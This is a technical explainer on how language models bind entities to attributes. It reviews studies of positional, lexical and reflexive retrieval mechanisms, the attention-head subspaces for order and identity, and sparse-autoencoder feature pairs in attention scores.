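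### A pointer or the finished answer?

Gur-Arieh et al. tested whether the inserted vector holds a pointer by using target entities that are missing from the original text. In their example, Ann loves cod in the second prompt, but "cod" appears nowhere in the original. The model should still output "cod" if the vector contains the answer itself, whereas a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to refer to in the original text.

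When the researchers made the swap in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the model did not answer with the missing entity. It used order instead, and its answers scattered around the place given by P. After the same swap one layer later, the model did answer with the missing entity. This is evidence against the explanation that the model simply doesn't output words missing from its text, since the later swap should then have failed too.

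In another test, they left the target in the text but blocked the last token from attending to it. After a swap in layer 18, the model could no longer give the target of the second prompt, but it could after a swap in layer 19. Both tests support the claim that the model first holds information that helps it find the answer and then retrieves the answer from the text.

The content of the pointer is less obvious. In the second prompt, "pie" belongs to the second group and goes with Ann, while in the original it belongs to the third group and goes with Pete. The pointer works despite these changes, so it can't depend on the place of "pie" or on its partner, and must somehow identify "pie" itself. The reflexive mechanism thus resembles the lexical one more than its name suggests, since both appear to search for an identity. The lexical mechanism looks for the token that has information about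 Ann, and the reflexive one looks for the token "pie". The pointer then differs from the answer in how the model can use it. In layer 18, the information can guide attention to "pie" but can't yet make the model produce the word.

### A formula for the mixture

To test whether the three mechanisms are enough to explain the model's answers, the researchers combined them in one formula. It gives each group i a score:

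Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}.

N is the density of a Gaussian (bell curve) centred at i_P with standard deviation σ. It adds most to the score of the positional group and less to the scores of groups further away. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms are one-hot, meaning that each raises the score of a single group. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

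The width of the bell curve depends on the place of the positional group in a list of n:

σ = α (i_P/n)² + β (i_P/n) + γ.

The weight w_pos is the same for every place, but w_lex and w_ref have a separate value for each of the 20 places. Together with α, β and γ, this makes 44 numbers to fit.

The four-group example shows how the width can change the answer. Suppose that the routes point to jam, ale and pie as before, with invented weights w_pos = 5, w_lex = 2 and w_ref = 1. With σ = 0.5, the scores of ale, jam, pie and tea are about 2.54, 3.99, 1.54 and 0.00. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.18, 0.75, 0.06 and 0.01, so the positional answer wins. With σ = 2, the scores are 2.88, 1.00, 1.88 and 0.60, and the probabilities are 0.62, 0.09, 0.23 and 0.06. The lexical answer now wins, although the weights are the same. This happens because a bell curve four times as wide is only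 a quarter as high, so a blurred positional signal loses to a sharp signal that it would otherwise have beaten.

To fit the formula, the researchers ran 150 swaps for each combination of i_P, i_L and i_R, 1.2 million in total. They averaged the results for each combination to get 8,000 probability distributions over the 20 groups. They used 70% of these for fitting and split the rest equally between validation and testing. The fitted bell curve was narrow at the start of the list, wider in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

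They measured the fit by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B on the music task:

| Prediction | Target first in its group | Target in the middle | Target last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Mixture without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Mixture without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
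| Mixture without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Bell curve for position alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| All probability on the positional group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full mixture averages 0.95, against 0.44 for a prediction based only on exact position and 0.50 for a uniform guess. Removing the lexical term barely lowers the score when the target comes first, and removing the reflexive term lowers it only a little when the target comes last, as we would expect from the other swaps.

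The contrast between 0.95 and 0.44 overstates how poorly order predicts the answers, because the measure gives low scores to overconfident predictions. If the model assigns 20% of the probability to the positional group, a prediction that puts 100% there has a similarity of about 0.39, however the model distributes the other 80%. Blurring the positional signal into a bell curve raises the average from 0.44 to 0.76, and the two other routes account for the rest of the improvement. In Qwen2.5-7B, the bell curve alone scores between 0.77 and 0.87 on the music and sports tasks, and the full mixture scores between 0.92 and 0.95.

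Gur-Arieh et al. report 95% agreement, but their formula predicts averages over 150 swaps, so this doesn't mean it predicts 95% of individual answers. If the lexical and positional groups each have half the probability on average, the model could be splitting probability evenly between them in every prompt, or strongly favoring one group in some prompts and the other in the rest. The fit can't distinguish these cases.

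The formula also leaves out some interactions that the researchers observed, because it only adds the three terms together. When i_L was close to i_P, the lexical peak grew and the positional peak shrank. When i_L was close to i_R, the reflexive signal suppressed the lexical one. The formula still fits well, which suggests that these interactions matter little for most combinations of places.

### Filler text and "lost in the middle"

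Real documents rarely list their facts one after the other, so the researchers put sentences without relevant entities, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups. They tested Gemma-2-2B on the box task with up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups, or about 10,000 tokens in total.

The mixture changed little even when the text was ten times as long. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism lost influence, and positional and mixed answers became slightly more common. The positional signal also blurred. At 10,000 tokens it had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group, but it remained stronger in the second half.

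Gur-Arieh et al. suggest that this combination of a weaker lexical signal and a noisier positional one might explain why models get "lost in the middle". *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) describes this effect as difficulty using information from the middle of a long text, with a strong preference for the beginning or the end. The effect's shape varies with the model, text length and task.

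The proposal is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. It comes from one small model on one task. The positional signal fails from the second group to about halfway through the list, so the failure is not centred on the middle. The swaps also measure which signal prevails, not where an unmodified model makes mistakes. Models remain accurate on short lists even when the positional signal is blurred, so one would need to show that errors in long texts occur where both signals are weak.

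Other papers trace the effect to causes that act earlier than retrieval. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes it to training on some tasks that require information from far back in the text and others that require it from near the end. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the structure of a transformer puts the middle at a disadvantage even before training. Either explanation could be compatible with the mixture of routes, because a bias from training or from the architecture might be what blurs the signal for order.

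### Models that encode position differently

Gur-Arieh et al. call the mixture a universal strategy, but all nine of their models apply rotary position encoding the same way in every layer. Many newer models vary the encoding between layers. They often alternate local layers, in which a token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, with global layers that cover the whole text. Some omit the rotation in the global layers.

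Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the swaps on 22 models with lists of 20 groups. Thirteen of these models use standard rotary encoding and nine use variants of it. Among answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, the positional mechanism had the largest share in every standard model, while either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share in each of the others. The positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in Gemma-4-2B. In Llama-3.1-8B, a standard model, it was only about 37%, so the two identity-based mechanisms together had a larger share.

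These models differ in much besides their encoding, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three models of 665 million parameters with the same training settings. On the box task, the positional mechanism accounted for 17.6% of answers in the first model, which had only global layers and used rotary encoding throughout. The share was similar, 19.4%, in the second model, where half of the layers were local. In the third, which also had no rotary encoding in its global layers, the positional share fell to 10.0%, and the lexical share was 68.6%, up from 56.6% in the first model.

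Enouen and Galhotra also trained linear classifiers to read each answer token's place in the list from the residual stream. Accuracy was 94.8% for the model with rotary encoding throughout and 82.7% for the one without it in the global layers. The classifiers identified the object in the box about 99% of the time in both models. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that order is harder to learn when the only layers with explicit position information attend to just a short stretch of text, so the model relies more on identity.

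A search by identity should find everything that matches but have trouble choosing between similar entries. When four keys in a long text shared two of their four words, the model without rotary encoding in its global layers retrieved the right value in 57.4% of cases, compared with 84.6% for the standard model. When it had to return several values for the same key, it scored 80.8%, compared with 35.0% for the standard model. Both results fit this expectation, though the comparison doesn't isolate retrieval from the other effects of changing the encoding.

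### Following the signals to other tokens

To find out where the model gets its binding information, which the swaps at the last token don't show, Gur-Arieh et al. also exchanged the residual streams at the entities in the list, again in Gemma-2-2B. Suppose the pen is in box A and the ball is in box Q, and the question asks for the ball's box. They replaced the streams at "A" and "Q" with those from a text in which the two objects had changed places. The labels and their order stayed the same, so if the model now answers "A", the stream at a label must contain information about the object in that box.

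A similar exchange, with the clauses in reverse order, tested for information about position. Both kinds of information were present and influenced the answer in layers 12 to 19. The reflexive pointer influenced it earlier, in layers 6 to 12.

The model normally answered 98% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 37% when the researchers blocked the last token from attending to the query entity (the entity named in the question) in layers 11 to 16, and to 8% when they also blocked its attention to the token after the query entity. Most of the information therefore reaches the last token through the query entity.

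Whether the query entity has to read its own earlier mention in the list depends on the target's position in its group. If the target comes first, as in a question about what is in box Q, this step is necessary, and blocking the query entity's attention to that mention and the token after it in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. If the target comes last, the model hardly needs this step, and accuracy was still 90% when the query entity couldn't attend to any entity in the list at any layer. The proposed mechanisms imply this difference, because the name in the question is enough for a lexical search, whereas the model has to fetch a reflexive pointer from the list.

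These experiments locate the signals by token and by layer. The main swap replaces the whole residual-stream vector at the last token, so it transfers P, L and R along with everything else in it, and the researchers infer the effect of each signal from the model's answers. The swap doesn't show which directions of the vector carry each signal, or which attention heads use it. The bell curve, for instance, could come from a single head whose queries for neighbouring places are hard to tell apart, or from several heads that each attend sharply to a slightly different group.

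## Order and identity features inside the attention score

Lee and colleagues applied contrastive covariance to the queries and keys of individual heads to find out which heads use order and identity, and along which directions.

The researchers wrote 3,000 prompts for Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. Each prompt puts nine objects in nine boxes (the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z, and so on) and asks which box one of the objects is in. The researchers kept the nine of the model's 1,024 heads that attend from the last token to the correct box at least 30% of the time. Choosing a box at random would succeed 11% of the time, so these heads do much better than chance, but a head can qualify and still attend to the wrong box in most prompts.

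### The two contrasts

In both contrasts, the query comes from the last token and the keys come from the box labels, such as "Z".

For order, every prompt lists the same objects, but their order varies, and the question is always about the same object, for example the jam. A matched pair combines the query with the key of the box in the same place in the list as the jam. A mismatched pair combines it with the key of a box in another place. Because the question never changes, the query can vary with the jam's place but not with the identity of the object asked about.

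For identity, the researchers copied every prompt and replaced the object being asked about, both in the list and in the question. "The jam is in box Z" becomes "the pen is in box Z", and the copy asks about the pen. The matched key is the one at "Z" in the original, and the mismatched key is the one at "Z" in the copy. The query must come from the original prompt for both keys, since the pen's query would match the pen's box. The two keys have the same label and the same place in the list, so they differ only in what the box contains.

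The order contrast is less clean. Suppose the query for the jam in place t is q = a_t + m, where a_t depends on the place and m is the same in every prompt and includes the identity of the jam. Suppose also that the key of a box in place s with object e is k = c_s + d_e, and that a_t and c_s each average to zero over the nine places. In matched pairs, s equals t and e is the jam. In mismatched pairs, s is one of the other eight places, for which the average of c_s is −c_t/8, and e is one of the other objects, for which the average of d_e is d̄. If objects and places are independent, the contrast is

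ΔC = (9/8) E[a_t c_tᵀ] + m (d_jam − d̄)ᵀ.

The first term comes from order. The second comes from identity, because the box in the right place is always the box with the jam. Shuffling the list can't remove the second term, which adds at most one direction to the result.

The contrast also can't separate a pair's place in the order from its distance to the question, because when all the sentences have the same form, the third pair is always about the same number of tokens from the end. Dai and colleagues separated the two by adding filler text.

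### Why the key at "Z" has to contain the jam

A head computes the key at "Z" from the residual stream at that token alone, so it can attend more to "Z" because of the jam only if an earlier layer has copied information about the jam there. An earlier layer can do this because "jam" comes before "Z" in the sentence.

If the prompt said "box Z contains the jam" instead, no information from "jam" could reach "Z". Replacing "jam" with "pen" would then not change the key at "Z", and the identity contrast would be zero. The lexical route therefore exists in these prompts only because the object comes before its box.

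### How many directions each signal uses

The order contrast usually has rank 2 or 3, and the identity contrast has rank 9 or 10. These ranks are more informative than the rank of 1 that Lee and colleagues found for each category, because each binding contrast combines queries that differ in the property being studied. With nine places, the order term alone could have had rank up to 8.

The researchers also varied the number of entities used to build the contrasts. The ranks differ between heads, but they level off once there are enough entities. For the identity contrast, the number of objects itself limits the rank, since the keys of five objects can differ along at most four directions. If the rank stops growing as more objects are added, the limit probably comes from the head and not from the choice of prompts.

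About ten directions are too few for every noun to have its own, but the head can still distinguish many objects if each has a different combination of coordinates. However, the contrast doesn't guarantee that the coordinates encode the exact word, since a property such as being edible would also distinguish jam from a pen.

To select an item in the middle of a list, a head needs at least two directions for order, as the earlier calculation with the coordinates s and s² showed. A rank of 2 or 3 is enough for this. But if one of two directions reflects the jam's identity, only one is left for order.

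Such a small subspace could also explain why order becomes blurred in the middle of a list. Suppose the keys for nine places lay evenly spaced on a half circle. A query that pointed at one key would give each adjacent key about 92% of the highest score, since adjacent keys would be 22.5 degrees apart. The first and last keys would each have only one neighbour, so fewer other keys would score nearly as high. This arrangement is hypothetical, but it shows that a single head could blur the order without any conflict between heads.

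When the researchers projected the queries and keys onto the order subspace, the vectors clustered by place in the list. In the identity subspace, they clustered by object. As with categories, the first principal component separated queries from keys, and the two were arranged in corresponding ways along the other components. For identity, the researchers also used UMAP, a plotting method that keeps close neighbours together but doesn't preserve distances. UMAP shows the clusters more clearly, but the alignment between queries and keys is easier to see in the principal components.

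Order is visible in the first few principal components of the queries and keys without any projection. Finding identity that way is harder because it requires searching through many combinations of components.

### Swapping order, identity or both

For the causal test, Lee and colleagues used another 1,000 prompts with questions about objects that had not been the query entity in the order contrast. This matters because the order contrast contains a direction specific to the jam, which should help little when the question is about something else. In each prompt, they swapped part of the key at the correct box label with the same part of the key at another label chosen at random.

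Swapping either subspace alone moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. The earlier toy example of a head that matches on two properties predicts this pattern. Swapping random subspaces of the same rank had a negligible effect. Together, the two subspaces span about a dozen of the head's 128 dimensions. The researchers ran the same test on binding heads in Qwen3-4B Instruct.

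These swaps measure the effect on attention, not on the model's answer. They also edit only the keys, so the evidence that the queries contain matching order and identity features comes from the contrasts and the plots.

Lee and colleagues did not isolate the reflexive mechanism, in which the model retrieves the answer through a direct pointer to it. One could look for this mechanism by changing only the label, so that the jam is in box K instead of box Z, and pairing the original query with each of the two keys. Their identity contrast cancels any such pointer because both keys have the same label. Their order contrast leaves the pointer in, because the box in the right place always has the right label. The order contrast's low rank suggests that the pointer contributes little to it, since distinguishing nine or more labels would probably take additional directions. Gur-Arieh et al. also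 found this mechanism to be weak when the answer comes last in its group, as the box label does here.

### Splitting a score into named parts

A swap shows that a subspace influences attention, but not how much it contributes to a particular score. To measure that contribution, Lee and colleagues use the fact that the score is linear in the query.

Let P_order be the projection onto the order subspace in query space, and P_id the projection onto the identity subspace. The researchers first take the order part out of the query, then take the identity part out of what is left:

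q_order = P_order q,

q_id = P_id (q − q_order),

q_rest = q − q_order − q_id.

Adding the three parts gives back q, so for any key k

q·k = q_order·k + q_id·k + q_rest·k.

Dividing everything by √d_head gives the same split for the attention logit.

Take a head with three dimensions, where order lies along the first axis and identity along the second. The query is q = (1, 2, 1), so its parts are (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two box labels have the keys (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Without the scaling, their scores divide as follows:

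| Key | Order | Identity | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The softmax depends only on the difference between the totals, which is 3. Order adds 2 to each score, so it contributes nothing to this difference. Identity contributes 4 in favour of the first label, and the remainder contributes 1 in favour of the second. A large contribution therefore explains a head's choice only if it differs between the tokens.

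The split is less definite when the two subspaces overlap. Suppose identity lies along the diagonal between the first two axes, in the direction (1, 1, 0), while order still lies along the first axis. Both subspaces then contain part of what the query has along the first axis, and whichever is removed first takes it:

| Removed first | Key | Order | Identity | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
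| Order | (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Order | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Identity | (2, 2, 0) | −1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Identity | (2, 0, 1) | −1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The totals are the same, but the contribution of order changes from 2 to −1. Lee and colleagues note this problem and remove order first because its subspace is smaller.

The remainder also changes with the sequence, so it isn't just everything outside the two subspaces. In this example, the two directions span the plane of the first two axes, and only (0, 0, 1) lies outside it. That part would add 0 to the first score and 1 to the second, but neither version of the split gives these values. First projecting the query onto the combined span of both subspaces would give a remainder that doesn't depend on the sequence, but the division between order and identity would still be ambiguous.

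A large remainder means that other parts of the query contribute to the score. They might include a pointer to the answer, some other property of the tokens, or a constant that raises every score equally and so has no effect on attention. The split doesn't show which of these make up the remainder.

Interpreting the named parts also requires some caution because only the query is split. The term q_order·k includes everything in the key that lies along the order part of the query, even if it is there for a reason unrelated to order. The QK attributions described on the interpretability research website Transformer Circuits Thread instead treat the score as a function of learned features in both the query and the key.

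Lee and colleagues illustrate their split of the attention logits with one prompt. The head relied more on identity than on order, and some of the logits remained unexplained. They point out that identity's share may be larger because its subspace has more dimensions. A random ten-dimensional subspace would capture on average about 8% of a query's squared length in a 128-dimensional head, compared with about 2% for a three-dimensional one. The split also revealed errors that are hard to see in the attention weights. The order part was too high for one wrong box, and the identity part was too high for another.

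### When the boxes exchange their contents

In these prompts, each object stays in its original box. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied what happens when the contents change. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt then includes an instruction to swap the items of Box S and Box R and a question about what Box R contains, to which the answer is the sock.

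The model can't rewrite what it stored at "rabbit" and "sock", because both words come before the instruction to swap. It could build an updated list of contents at the instruction or later, or it could leave the original pairs as they are and redirect the search when the question arrives. If the three pairs have the tags 0, 1 and 2, a question about Box R would normally lead to tag 0. After the swap, the model would search for tag 1 instead and find the sock where the text first mentioned it. Oh and Demberg call this retrieval-conditioned rebinding.

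To choose between these accounts, the researchers copied residual-stream vectors between prompts in Gemma2-9B. Information about the sock reached the answer directly from its original mention, while information about the two boxes took effect mainly from the swap instruction onward. Replacing the vector at the full stop after the instruction affected only the box named in the question, whereas a complete updated list should have affected all the boxes. Replacing the vector at the last token had a stronger effect for every box, but this result is less informative because the last token should have a strong effect under either account. They obtained consistent results with five boxes and an additional, irrelevant swap.

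They then looked for the heads involved with path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another. Working backwards from the answer, they replaced these signals with signals from prompts whose boxes had different contents, and kept the heads whose replacement lowered the probability of the right answer most. They describe the resulting circuit as a sequence of steps:

1. Binding anchors write information about the box into the residual stream.
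2. Swap transmitters carry this information along the swap instruction.
3. Position updaters use it to attend to the appropriate earlier box.
4. Dereferencers read the updated tag and pass it on.
5. Answer retrievers use what the dereferencers supply to attend to the right object.

The names come from earlier work on entity tracking. The evidence for the separate roles is uneven. In Gemma2-9B, no binding anchors remained after the researchers removed heads that contributed little. They suggest other heads may carry the information, or it may already be in the residual stream.

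The whole circuit in this model has 38 of 672 heads. With the other heads' outputs replaced by averages, it chose the right object in 89% of cases. The full model chose it every time, and random sets of 38 heads did so in 34%, about chance for three objects. The circuits in the other models were also small:

| Model | Heads in circuit | Full model | Circuit | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 38 of 672 | 100% | 89% | 34% |
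| Gemma3-12B | 83 of 768 | 100% | 91% | 38% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 71% | 71% | 34% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 99% | 84% | 38% |

The dereferencers were the best candidates for heads that search by tag. The researchers took these heads' attention weights from a prompt whose answer was in the first pair and inserted them into the original prompt, whose answer was in the second. This raised the logit of "rabbit", the object in the original prompt's first pair, by 6.79, which shows that these heads strongly influence which pair supplies the answer. In a control where the prompts differed only in their objects, the logit of the other prompt's answer, "egg", rose by just 0.26. This small effect is unsurprising because attention weights determine only where a head reads.

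### Moving tags in queries and keys

To test whether the dereferencers compare tags, Oh and Demberg estimated a tag direction separately for the queries and the keys of each head, using 100 prompts with random words. For each tag, they averaged the last-token queries over the prompts whose answer had that tag, and the keys over the box and object tokens that carried it. The difference between the averages for tags i and j is the direction that should turn one tag into the other.

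Averaging cancels out the random words, so these directions should contain little about identity. They can contain a pair's place in the order, and probably also its token position. This makes them closer to the order subspace of Lee and colleagues than to the identity subspace.

The researchers made three interventions on 300 examples. They shifted the query from the correct tag i to another tag j, exchanged tags i and j in the keys, or did both. If a head attends where the tags match, either change alone should move its attention to the other pair, and the two together should cancel out. They also changed the keys of only the boxes or only the objects.

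The measure ΔR is the change in log(M_j/M_i), where M_i and M_j are the total attention to the tokens with each tag. Positive values mean that attention moves toward the other pair:

| Change | Gemma2-9B | Gemma3-12B | Llama3.2-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.10 | 0.17 |
| Query | 2.66 | 0.26 | −0.46 | 0.18 |
| Keys of boxes and objects | 2.08 | 0.29 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
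| Keys of boxes only | 1.92 | −0.33 | 2.23 | 1.59 |
| Keys of objects only | 2.25 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Query and keys together | −0.12 | −0.04 | 1.69 | 0.98 |

Gemma2-9B fits the prediction well. A ΔR of 2.66 multiplies the attention ratio by about 14, and a ΔR of 2.08 multiplies it by 8. With both changes, the ratio nearly returns to its original value. However, the query shift changed which pair received the most attention in only 47% of examples. The two changes cancelled less completely in the answers. The query shift raised the logit of the other object relative to the correct one by 4.25, and both changes together still raised it by 1.57, compared with 0.48 for a random direction.

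Changing the keys of the boxes in Gemma2-9B moved attention but raised this relative logit by only 0.04, while changing the keys of the objects raised it by 4.35. This makes sense because a head that attends to "S" instead of "R" copies information from a box label, but the answer has to be an object.

The evidence from Gemma3-12B is much weaker, though Oh and Demberg see a weak version of the same pattern. The query shift multiplied the attention ratio by only about 1.3 and changed which pair received the most attention in 4% of examples, compared with 8% for a random direction.

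In the Llama models, changing the keys moved attention, shifting the query had little effect in the expected direction, and the two changes did not cancel out when combined. Llama3.2-3B often gets the task wrong, but the results were nearly the same when the researchers kept only the examples it answered correctly. They conclude that these models carry the binding information mainly in the keys.

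The queries in the Llama models must still contain something that responds to the tags in the keys, because adding a vector δ to a key changes its score by q·δ, which is zero unless the query has a component along δ. The average difference between queries may have failed to capture this component. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that their method could miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly, distributes over several subspaces or transforms from layer to layer.

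This is in some tension with the results of Lee and colleagues, who found corresponding order clusters in the queries and keys of Llama 3.1-8B. The two studies used different tasks and selected different heads, so both results may be correct. One could test this by shifting the queries within the order subspace of the nine binding heads and checking whether attention moves to another box.

### Binding heads that search an image

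Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on image search in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. They gave the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked, for example, for the letter inside the star. They identified 16 binding heads that match the word "star" to the correct panel. A separate search for influential queries and keys selected mostly the same heads. They then copied activations from a second run, which had the shapes in a different order and asked for another shape, such as the heart. When they copied the queries of eight heads, the model gave the letter inside the heart in the original image in 81.0% of cases. When they copied the image keys for eight heads, it gave the original image's letter at the position where the second image had the star in 83.1% of cases. When they copied both, it gave the original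 image's letter at the position where the second image had the heart in 95.0% of cases.

The queries therefore mainly carry the request, and the keys carry the layout that the heads search. The separation isn't perfect, because in 8.1% of cases the copied queries led the model to the heart's location in the other image. Gandikota and colleagues explain that the model works out the location while these heads are running, so some of the later queries already contain part of the result. The same heads also worked when the question named a colour or a drawn object such as a cat. Unlike order tags, these requests describe what a panel contains. The heads use that description to find a location, and other heads read the letter there.

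## Finding attention features without naming them first

Contrastive covariance finds only properties that a researcher has thought of in advance. Other methods start from a model's activations or weights, and researchers name the features afterwards. If these methods also find category and binding features, those features are less likely to be a product of the contrasts that researchers chose. So far, the methods have found several features that resemble categories but revealed much less about binding.

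### A score as a sum over pairs of features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature i has a fixed direction d_i, and at each token it has an activation z_i, which is zero for most features. The vector is then

x = Σ_i z_i d_i + b + e,

where the bias b is the same for every token and the error e is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training only rewards accurate sums with few active features. Researchers name the features later, usually by reading the texts in which each one is most active.

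Since the attention score is bilinear, we can replace both tokens with such sums and multiply out. Let q_i = W_Q d_i be the query that feature i would produce alone, and k_j = W_K d_j the key that feature j would produce. The biases contribute q_b and k_b. The formula in Liu and Deng (2026), *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, is

ℓ = (1/√d_head) [Σ_i Σ_j z_i z′_j q_i·k_j + Σ_i z_i q_i·k_b + Σ_j z′_j q_b·k_j + q_b·k_b],

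where z stands for activations at the token that reads and z′ for activations at the token it may read from. The formula leaves out the error and the normalisation that models apply before computing queries and keys. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had already split attention scores into feature pairs in a model trained on the board game Othello, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used the same idea to trace circuits.

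Without rotary encoding, the second and fourth terms are the same for every token the head could attend to, so they cancel in the softmax. Only the feature pairs and the products of the query bias with key features can change how the head divides its attention among tokens.

As an example, take the question about the fruit in a list. At the last token, the feature "fruit wanted" has activation 2 and "answer comes next" has activation 1. At "peach", the active features are "fruit" (3) and "list item" (2), and at "bus" they are "vehicle" (3) and "list item" (2). With invented values for the scaled products of queries and keys, the scores are as follows:

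| Term | At "peach" | At "bus" |
|---|---|---|
| "Fruit wanted" with the item's category | 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 | 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 |
| "Fruit wanted" with "list item" | 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 |
| "Answer comes next" with the item's category | 1 × 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5 | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 |
| "Answer comes next" with "list item" | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Query bias with "list item" | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 |
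| Total | 7 | 2.5 |

The head scores "peach" 4.5 higher than "bus", and this difference comes entirely from the two terms that involve the item's category. The pair "answer comes next" and "list item" is the second-largest term at "peach", but it doesn't affect the difference because it adds the same amount at "bus".

### Feature pairs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They calculated how much each head contributes to the influence of one feature on another in the next layer, then expanded the attention scores of the heads with large contributions.

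One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The relevant heads combine a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys at "Sally", without changing what the heads copy from that token. The model then gave generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". The researchers had to edit roughly 3–10% of the model's heads for this, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate for the edit.

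The "name of aunt/uncle" feature looks like a category but is closer to binding in one respect, because what it records about Sally comes from the preceding text rather than from the word "Sally" itself. Earlier heads attend from "Sally" to the title before it and add the information that the previous token was "Aunt". This resembles the lexical route, in which a label's key contains the object mentioned before it.

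In another example, the model completes a French sentence about the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (big). When the researchers weakened "opposite" features in the queries, the model began to predict words like "petit" and "faible" (weak). Weakening "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect. "Adjective" is an ordinary category, though a grammatical one.

In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the keys at the correct option contained a different kind of feature, "correct answer" features, which matched query features for an upcoming multiple-choice answer. They also interacted with the query bias, so the heads have some tendency to attend to correct answers whatever the prompt. The researchers tested the mechanism by weakening these features at the correct option and adding them to a wrong one. The question comes before the options here,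 as in the prompts where Llama-70B appears to mark matching items while reading a list. "Correct answer" is plausibly a mark of this kind, and the researchers found it without specifying it first.

Kamath and colleagues also asked the model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" because the colour and fruit features matched, and others attended when the features clashed, as with "red". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads distinguished right from wrong sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23 and 18 + 6 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The match between "yellow" and "banana" depends on a fact about bananas, not on their belonging to a category or on a pairing in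 the text. Entity binding is one of the topics the researchers hope to study next.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing heads in the same model and describes a head that unexpectedly attends from a country to cities outside it. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. After subtracting the averages, the researchers found that the query for a country had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones.) In the residual stream, a country and its cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head's matrices reverse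 the relation. A head can therefore use category to avoid the members of a group as well as to find them.

The researchers discovered this by noticing odd examples, guessing the rule and writing sentences to test it, not by expanding scores, so in effect they named the property first. But feature pairs helped explain an example that the tokens alone couldn't. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The largest term paired an "Ivory Coast" feature in the query with a "Zambian" feature in the key. An earlier head had copied the Zambian information to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

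### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Researchers can also compute the products q_i·k_j for all pairs of features in a dictionary without running the model on any text. Liu and Deng did this for two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. For each head, they treated every feature as a query and applied a softmax over all the features as keys. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten strongest keys receive more than 95% of its attention. A key hub is a feature that receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention of its ten strongest queries.

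On average across layers, 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B were query specialists. Key hubs were rarer, at 6% and 0.9%. These figures describe the weights more than the model's behaviour, because when the model runs, a head divides its attention among tokens that each combine many features.

To test the predictions on text, the researchers removed one feature at a time from the residual stream. As a control, they removed a feature of similar size that was active at the same token but wasn't a specialist of either type. Removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention more than the control did in 93–100% of cases, depending on the model and layer, and removing a key hub did so in 88–98%. This is good evidence that the weights can be used to identify features that steer attention. The test used the text that activated each feature most strongly, so the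 effects may be smaller on other text.

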